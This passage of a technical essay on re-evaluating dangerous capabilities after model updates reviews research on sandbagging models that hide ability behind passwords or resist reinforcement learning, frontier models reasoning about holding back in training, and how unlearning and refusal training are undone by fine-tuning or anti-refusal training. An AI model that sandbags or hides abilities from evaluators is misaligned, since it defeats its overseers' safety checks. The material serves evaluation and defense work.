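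They also worried that a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million weights, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, but they could still be unlocked with few demonstrations.

### Larger models and stronger locks

These models were small even for 2024. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea on a model ten times larger, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. It had 160 person-hours but was not allowed to train the models, and it classified only one of the five correctly. Its prompts raised the scores of some models that had no password more than those of one of the models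 that did.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full performance of both locked models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the contest. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not locked, in one case by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. This made it harder for the team to tell hidden ability from ordinary room for improvement. The distinction matters less for a claim of inability, because a large enough rise would disprove the claim whatever the reason for the earlier low score.

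Reinforcement learning looks less dependable as a way to recover a hidden ability than it did in 2024. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-weight model, to write faulty code when a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Its code passed about 65% of the tests without the sign and 20% with it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries, and the most firmly locked model almost never tried good answers on tasks with the sign, so its score on them stayed roughly flat. Fine-tuning on correct examples from a smaller model restored the ability within about 100 training steps.

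Jang and colleagues deliberately trained this resistance into the model. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about their situation, though this is still well short of holding back successfully.

Even fine-tuning on correct examples can fall short. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports results for two kinds of locked Mistral model, one locked with a password and one "circuit-broken", meaning trained so that certain topics disrupt its internal processing. The password-locked base model reached 57.8% with five worked examples in the prompt but only 39.2% with a light form of fine-tuning. The circuit-broken model did better with the fine-tuning, reaching 55.2%, compared with 26.8% from the worked examples. By contrast, *Reference-Grafting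 Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) treats fine-tuning as the standard to match, and reports that a different method equaled it on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

In each of these experiments, ordinary prompts did not elicit the hidden ability and another method recovered much of it, but the method that worked varied by model. If an evaluator tries one method on v2 and sees no gain, the result is evidence that the method doesn't work on v2, but weaker evidence that v2 lacks the ability.

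### Refusal training and unlearning

A model can have an ability that doesn't show in its default answers, even if no one meant to hide it. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow unlearning as one way this could happen, when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it. The ordinary safety training that nearly every released model receives carries the same risk. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) summarizes earlier studies as finding that popular forms of this training change the weights only slightly and leave dangerous knowledge in place, and that hostile prompts or even unrelated fine-tuning can bring it back.

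Che and colleagues found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo the unlearning methods they tested. Some of their fine-tuning used biology papers, so the model may have learned the material again. Greenblatt and colleagues had raised the same doubt about earlier work of this kind, where fine-tuning might have either revealed an ability the model still had or taught it again.

For comparison, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text on the biology in question and then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, so they never had the knowledge. These models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant papers, whereas earlier safeguards added after pre-training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly disabled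 the safeguard in models that had seen the biology and then gone through circuit-breaking. The encyclopedia text could hardly have taught those models the specialist answers, so they must already have had most of the knowledge.

In some cases, the hidden knowledge shows up when the question format changes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut the success rate of hazardous open-ended requests by 91.4% on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. But the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the method mostly taught the model to refuse.

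A developer could hide a rise in elicitable capability without meaning to. If v2 learns more than v1 in pre-training and then goes through stronger safety training, its default answers to dangerous questions may fall back to chance accuracy, and comparing them with v1's default answers would show no change.

Even if a model really lacks some knowledge, it may still be able to do a task that requires it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models performed well. Adding circuit-breaking blocked this, but none of the defenses withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. The researchers note that someone who can find the passages could also read them without the model, so the model may add little. It would add more if the material were hard for an amateur to understand. A claim of inability has to account for the documents and other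 resources that people in the threat model could supply.

The measurements in this part of the argument come from open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. It is less certain whether safety training hides knowledge to the same degree in the largest commercial models, because outsiders can't freely fine-tune most of them.

### What unchanged answers do support

Default scores are still the right evidence for claims about ordinary use. A hospital that wants to know whether a new version will start giving patients doses without a warning should test it with the kinds of questions patients ask. The 1% bound from 300 clean results is then relevant, provided the test questions resemble the real ones and the settings stay the same.

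Another fair objection to relying on locked models is that researchers designed all of them to underperform, and natural hidden abilities may work differently. A password lock can be a simple rule, while a real model's underperformance might depend on its context in complicated ways. A locked model's strong answers may also be unusually easy to recover because training had recently reinforced them. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about innocent elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that success on a model that a few prompts can unlock is weak evidence of how a method would do on more capable models.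 They built a model that resists prompting much better, though it only partly resists further training.

Redwood Research is less concerned about the difference. It argues that if a model underperforms because of some simple disposition, a few examples should be enough to remove that disposition, however it arose. Tests on several kinds of locked model would strengthen this argument.

This objection mostly concerns how well elicitation works. If natural hidden abilities are harder to bring out than locked ones, a low score is even weaker evidence of inability. If natural hidden abilities are rare, the 0.30 in the earlier example may be too high for many updates. Locked models show that an ability can be hidden, but not how often this happens. The developer may have other grounds for a lower figure, such as knowing that the update changed only the greeting in the system prompt. The claim of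 inability then rests on what the developer knows about the update, and the unchanged answers add only a little support. The figure could also be high even if nothing is hidden, because after a long further training run v2 may be better at using tools that the default test never gave it.

Comparing default answers is most useful as a quick check for signs that capability has risen. In the Bayesian example, if a developer makes 1,000 updates, 300 of them would raise elicitable capability. The default answers would change visibly in 60 of those 300 and in 35 of the other 700. When the answers change visibly, the probability that capability rose is therefore 60 out of 95, or about 63%, roughly double the initial 30%. That is a good reason to begin elicitation at once, ahead of the developer's re-testing schedule. But the answers would not change visibly in the other 240 updates that raise capability,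 so unchanged answers are no reason to cancel elicitation.

The evaluator can make this check more sensitive with little extra work by adding easier tasks from the same field, on which v1 succeeds perhaps a third or half of the time, so that an improvement would change the score. It also helps to count refusals separately from failed attempts. If v1 tried all 300 tasks and failed while v2 refused all 300, both would score zero, but the evaluator would know that v2's score is almost no evidence of what it can do.

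## Whether further training adds ability or makes existing ability easier to reach

Elicitation takes a lot of skilled labor, so developers want to know whether some updates leave the old results valid. An update that only continues training is the most promising candidate, because v2 then inherits v1's pre-training. If capabilities come mostly from pre-training, as AI as Normal Technology argued in 2023, a developer could argue that thorough elicitation of v1 has already found whatever v2 can do.

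That argument holds only if further training adds no ability and the old elicitation brought out nearly everything v1 could do. Most of the research concerns the first premise, but the second is often weaker because evaluators try only some of the procedures their budget allows.

### What later training did for GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment on how much OpenAI's later training had improved GPT-4 as an agent. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, such as solving programming puzzles, repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering hard science questions with web access. The versions of GPT-4 worked inside the same basic scaffold, with a short prompt and two tools, one for system commands and one for Python code. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had leveled off by that limit.

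The GPT-4 base model, which had only been pre-trained, succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version succeeded on 30±6% (margins are 95% confidence intervals). METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded figures, and notes that switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 produced about the same gain.

METR then tried to raise the June version's success rate. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. The success rate rose 8 points to 38±6%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two ready-made agents, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse with the same model than METR's basic scaffold.

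METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. It also suggested, more tentatively, that large further gains are hard to get once this is done competently.

The estimates may be too high for two reasons. METR chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, and it included some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. This selection may exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, and more work would probably have raised the 5%.

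Other limitations may instead have led METR to underestimate the gains from elicitation. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which may have more room for easy improvement because they are further from what OpenAI had already trained for. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, and it left out obvious techniques such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. It had also put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have scored too low, which would make the gains from elicitation look small compared with the gain from one model to the next.

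The experiment does not show whether the 26 points came from new ability or from easier access to ability gained in pre-training. Either way, someone who used the base model's score to estimate the June version's would have been too low by a factor of six.

### One attempt or many

One way to separate new ability from easier access is to let the old version try the same problem many times. If it succeeds in one attempt out of 50, it could already solve the problem, though unreliably. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. They generated n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed:

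pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 attempts at one problem from each version, and 5 are correct for the old version and 40 for the new one. Then pass@1 is 5% for the old version and 40% for the new. For 50 attempts:

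Old version: 1 − C(95, 50) / C(100, 50) ≈ 1 − 0.028 ≈ 97%

New version: 1 − C(60, 50) / C(100, 50) ≈ 100%

The update made a single attempt eight times as likely to succeed, but it adds only about 3 points for someone who can make 50 attempts. (The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k would give 92% for the old version. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that it is biased.)

These figures assume that someone can recognize the correct attempt. A version of Codex that the researchers had fine-tuned further solved 37.7% of their problems with one attempt. When they sampled 100 attempts per problem and used the problem's tests to select a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead selected the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. An attacker who can run each piece of code on a private copy of the target can also test every attempt, so the relevant comparison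 is 97% with 100%. For an amateur who cannot tell good instructions from bad and can follow them only once, the comparison is closer to 5% with 40%.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that large values of k eventually produce correct answers by chance when there are few possible answers. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time.

Imagining unlimited attempts doesn't help either. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited resampling. Taken literally, that could include every problem because, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, any language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. That paper therefore considers what a model can solve with large but finite computation.

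### Evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens

Much of the further training that improves mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after such training. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The paper also tests models on programming and on mathematical questions about images.

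The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions more likely but added no new ones, and made some existing ones too rare to find. This effect is often called sharpening.

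To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind them for the hardest school mathematics problems each model solved. The starting model gave sound reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are even less likely because the code has to pass a set of tests.

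*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best 2026 evidence for sharpening and extends the result to agents. It compared 14 base models with their released counterparts on three benchmarks that require repeated use of tools. The models came from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families and had 3 to 35 billion effective weights. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56.0% for the released version. The released version was far more consistent, solving 26.0% of the tasks on every attempt, while the base version did so for none.

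This comparison has weaknesses. The base models ran in a light harness with a simple prompt and forgiving rules for reading their tool calls, while the released models used each benchmark's standard setup because they performed worse in the light harness. The researchers also switched off the long reasoning mode of every released model that has one, which an attacker would leave on. And the developers had not fully disclosed how they trained the models, so the training may have included much besides reinforcement learning.

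Oh and colleagues dealt with the last problem by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct themselves on two puzzle games, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 20.7% | 46.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| FrozenLake | 26.3% | 63.7% | 89.1% | 74.1% |

Making the model's attempts more varied on problems it kept failing recovered part of the loss, but pass@128 stayed below its starting value in both games.

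### Evidence that it can add ability

Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that it could. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) summarize the claim: prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

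Abdulsalam and colleagues provide some of the clearest 2026 evidence that further training can add ability. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of symbols and rules for rewriting them, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary steps did not fit within this limit, so the model had to combine several steps into one. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

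The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which had to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. After this training, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the output limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem. Each solution used a valid shortcut that nobody had demonstrated.

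The output limit matters in a safety case because Qwen3-4B might have solved many of the longer problems, though slowly, if it had been allowed to write more. It could nearly always solve the problems that fitted within the limit. An evaluator with a larger token budget could therefore have found a much smaller difference between the versions, although the shortcuts were still new in practice.

Other positive results are harder to interpret. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after training, an agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the best score in 16 attempts by its starting model, GLM 4.5 Air. But the starting model might have caught up with more attempts, since those in Yue and colleagues' study sometimes needed hundreds. A result in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* is weak support for a general claim because it involves only three problems, from the American mathematics competition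 AIME 2025. The paper reports that its method enabled Qwen3-4B-Base to solve them, while neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one did.

### Why both sides can be right

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward on problems that a model never solves, as happened with the locked models that imitated random text. GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these experiments, makes attempts at a problem more likely if they score above their group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of including a success.

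Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a way around this. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They used five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points from the starting models, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning scored higher than its base model at every k they tested.

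Training on easier problems can also help a model solve harder ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task with five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, it completes the task with probability 0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024 and will probably fail in all of 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7^5 ≈ 0.17. Training has only made the model more reliable at each step, but the whole task has gone from practically impossible to feasible. Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

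In this example, v1 would need about 1,230 attempts for a 95% chance of completing the task, and v2 would need 17. The difference is much smaller for someone who can check each step before starting the next. That person would need on average 5 / 0.3 ≈ 17 single-step attempts with v1 and 5 / 0.7 ≈ 7 with v2. So whether the update makes a new task possible depends partly on what the people in the threat model can check.

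Researchers also disagree about when in training a model can gain new ability from reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a model from partway through pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems, but after supervised fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and not pass@32. By contrast, a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes work suggesting that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only if supervised fine-tuning has first supplied the basic skills. A developer therefore can't safely infer from a training method's name alone that it added no new ability.

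### Eliciting or teaching

The same uncertainty arises when an evaluator fine-tunes a model to elicit an ability and the model's score rises, as happened with the unlearned biology models.

The amount and content of the training give some indication of which has happened. When a single worked example restores a password-locked model's performance on thousands of different problems, that example can't have contained all the skill involved. Thousands of training steps on specialist papers, however, could well have taught the model the subject. Improvement from training that contains no information about the right answers is an even clearer sign that the model already had the ability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which random rewards improved reasoning scores, though only for Qwen models. It suggests that random rewards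 reinforce the answers a model already tends to give, which helps if those answers are usually correct. Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen models, so their results may partly reflect how much these models had already learned.

The evaluator can also try to reproduce the gain without changing the weights. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cites experiments in which base models matched, on the difficult benchmarks MATH500 and GPQA, models trained by reinforcement learning, using only a sampling method that favored answers the base models were already likely to give. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) explains that if most gains were of this kind, better sampling could achieve them too, and further training would level off at a limit set by pre-training.

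A third check measures the average probability the old version assigns to each token of the new version's solutions. Yue and colleagues tried this on two AIME problems and found that the base model assigned quite high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite for the solutions its model produced. Because the measure is an average, a long solution can score as likely even if the old version would almost never complete it without a mistake.

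Improvement on tasks outside the training data can mean either that training added ability or that it made existing ability easier to reach. Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from one subject to unlock a model's ability in several. This suggests the ability already existed, because the demonstrations contained nothing about the other subjects. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model was tested on 9 circuits and on 7 of them correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general operation.

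An inability claim often doesn't depend on whether training reveals an ability or creates it. If the people in the threat model have the weights, suitable examples and enough money to fine-tune, they can end up with a dangerous model either way. It does matter whether that training fits within the elicitation budget.

The distinction matters when evaluators can do something that attackers can't. Suppose attackers can only send prompts, while the evaluator fine-tunes v2 on 2,000 expert solutions and raises the model's score from 10% to 60%. If v2 already had the ability, a clever prompt might also reach 60%. If v2 learned the ability from the solutions, prompting alone may never get that far, and the 60% overstates the risk. Without good evidence that fine-tuning added the ability, the cautious choice is to assume attackers can reach 60%.

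### Which old scores can stand

Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities easier to reach, v1's elicited scores would not automatically apply to v2. If v1 solves a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 36% chance of failing all of 1,024 attempts, and the evaluator would record a zero. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks could make v2 solve the task routinely without adding any ability in Yue and colleagues' sense. The developer has already paid for this training, so an attacker gets the improvement without spending any of the elicitation budget.

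METR's experiment shows that an old score is no longer reliable evidence of inability after the first training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. The same applies after reinforcement learning on the dangerous task, its individual steps or similar tasks, and after fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. More pre-training on relevant text is at least as strong a reason to doubt the old score, since it can add knowledge that v1 never had.

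The case for keeping the old score is strongest after a short round of fine-tuning on tone, formatting or refusals, with no new subject matter and no practice at solving problems. Even then, evaluators should have originally tested a version that already followed instructions and used tools well, fine-tuned it on good answers to the dangerous task, and allowed as many checked attempts as the threat model does. The old score should also have been far enough below the threshold to allow for a moderate error. METR's small gain on the June version of GPT-4 gives this exception some support, but it comes from one model in 2024 and from tasks not chosen to represent dangerous abilities.

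## Choosing elicitation methods for the new version

When the old scores no longer count as evidence, the evaluator has to elicit v2's abilities again, usually without the time or money to try every method fully. Which methods to choose depends partly on what the people in the threat model could do to v2 themselves, and on why v2 might score below its ability. For example, a clearer prompt can help if v2 misunderstood an instruction, but extra attempts won't help if it refuses every time.

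The evaluator can improve the prompts, build a better scaffold, allow more computation, use a helpful-only variant, fine-tune on demonstrations or train with reinforcement learning. These methods are listed roughly in order of the resources they require. The earlier methods still matter when the later ones are used, because a fine-tuned model still needs a good scaffold and enough time to finish its work.

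### Prompts and worked examples

Anyone who can send text to a model can reword the prompt or add worked examples to it. These changes mainly fix failures of communication, such as an answer in the wrong format or without its reasoning steps. They take little enough effort to include in every evaluation, and more demanding methods don't always work better. On the password-locked Mistral model, five worked examples recovered more performance than light fine-tuning did.

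The effects are erratic, though. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran to find sandbagging models, the testing team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. Some, such as Bible verses and instructions to do badly, should not have helped an honest model, but even apparently irrelevant prompts raised honest models' scores. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the team could not use a trusted model to work out the size of a normal gain.

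Trying many prompts can also produce an apparent gain by chance. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 16 prompts on 100 tasks each. Each measured score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 16 scores will on average be about 49%, a gain of 9 points from chance alone. The team in the contest correctly came to suspect one model after a gain of 8 points, but it also wrongly suspected all three honest models.

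Evaluators need to work on the prompts whatever the threat model, but that work is not enough on its own. A gain from prompting that appears again on fresh tasks counts towards the elicited score, but one of the two sandbagging models barely responded to prompts.

### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold can remove failures that no prompt wording would fix, such as lost memory, missing tools or output that another program can't read. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

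The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning state, which outsiders cannot read, and condenses earlier material so that a long session fits into the model's input, a process called compaction.

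The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort. The 62.7% is from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the effort setting seemed to matter enormously, although "none" beat "low". In the adapter, it hardly mattered. The model mostly needed to keep its earlier reasoning, but an evaluator who had only the Standard harness might have concluded that it needed to think longer. ARC Prize changed two features at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

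The adapter harness scored higher than Standard and was also cheaper. Its runs cost $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for Standard runs. An attacker would therefore have no financial reason to choose Standard.

The Standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW's own coverage made the same mistake, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, both from the Standard harness. When a claim is only about what Astra cannot do, the adapter score is the relevant one.

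ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model built a program to find routes, added combat rules, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested didn't have those tools. A safety evaluator should count the combined performance, since a person misusing the model can use the same tools.

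Building a scaffold takes API access and an engineer's time, and an outside evaluator may not have every feature available to the provider's staff. The effort may bring little improvement, as METR found with the June version of GPT-4. A scaffold can also fail with one version because it suits the other better, as when a LangChain scaffold could not parse the March version's answers. Scaffolding doesn't address refusals or sandbagging. Since users can build or download scaffolds, this method is needed even when the threat model is limited to ordinary customers.

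### More computation and more attempts

Agents read and write tokens at every step, and most evaluations stop them after a fixed number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to test the effect of raising this limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

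AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% after another 3.7 doublings, at roughly 650 million tokens. If the threshold for concern were 20%, the model would look safe when tested with 2 million tokens but not with 50 million.

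AISI later found the same pattern over longer tasks in tests on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One of these tests, *The Last Ones*, is a 32-step attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get them. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

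A token budget that is too small stops a model from finishing tasks it could otherwise do, starting with the longest. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models complete 80% of cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

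AISI itself often uses the 2.5-million limit with a simple scaffold, because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate the task length. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. The results are useful for tracking trends across models, but they are poor evidence that a model can't do something.

The gains depend heavily on the kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than usual, summarized the models' earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

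| Benchmark | Highest typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

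The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because evaluators already run them with large token budgets. AISI puts their gain at about 25% when it is measured from a baseline of 1 million tokens instead. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet a far larger one still made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when the model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

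External feedback matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Both figures count a question as correct if any of the model's answers was right. Evaluators should give the model the feedback that the people in the threat model would have. In a laboratory, for example, those people might not discover an error until weeks later.

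To judge whether a budget is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling. If y(B) is the score at the full budget B, the remaining rate of growth is:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log10(2)

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they describe growth as weak when g is below 1. If a version solves 46% of tasks by 25 million tokens and 49% by 50 million, then g = 3 / 0.301 ≈ 10, and the evaluator has stopped much too early. The test is strict. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, g reaches about 1.9 if just two runs first succeed in the second half of the budget. All ten models that AISI ran on its 71 short cyber tasks still had g above 1 at 50 million tokens.

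A token budget that was ample for v1 may be too small for v2, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of six models stopped improving earlier than the newer ones, which generally kept improving at larger budgets. Scores can also level off for opposite reasons. On *The Last Ones*, the scores of both the oldest and the newest model leveled off before the limit. The oldest probably stopped improving because the task was beyond it, and the newest because it had already completed most of the steps.

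More computation requires money but hardly any access. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, 100 tasks with five runs each would cost around $5,000 per version. Irregular recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is a sensible guide to what a criminal business would find profitable, but it is less suitable for an attacker with one valuable target, who may be willing to pay well above the lowest cost per success.

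### A helpful-only variant

Prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets don't remove a trained refusal, though a jailbreak may get around it. A helpful-only variant avoids this problem. The developer can build one during training, and anyone with the weights can produce something similar by training the released model to comply.

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did no worse on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On one test of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused.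 The version given this training and further work on biology exceeded the experts' baseline of about 20%.

The same treatment did not improve the model's cybersecurity scores, because the model had never refused those tasks. An evaluator could quickly check which situation applies by counting refusals in the default answers.

Anti-refusal training also failed to counter sandbagging in the tests by Taylor and colleagues. Refusals dropped to near zero, but no model improved, and scores on most tasks fell during training. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies that recovered hidden abilities this way often trained on requests much closer to the tested tasks, which may explain the difference. If training damages the helpful-only variant, its low scores could make a capable v2 look harmless, so the evaluator should compare the variant with the released version on ordinary tasks before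 relying on it.

The evaluator needs a helpful-only variant even if the threat model assumes no access to the weights, because jailbreaks may appear after release and users can split a harmful request into parts that look innocent. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as an upper estimate of what people could get from that model in these ways. The variant needs to be made from v2, because v1's variant lacks any abilities the update may have added.

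### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

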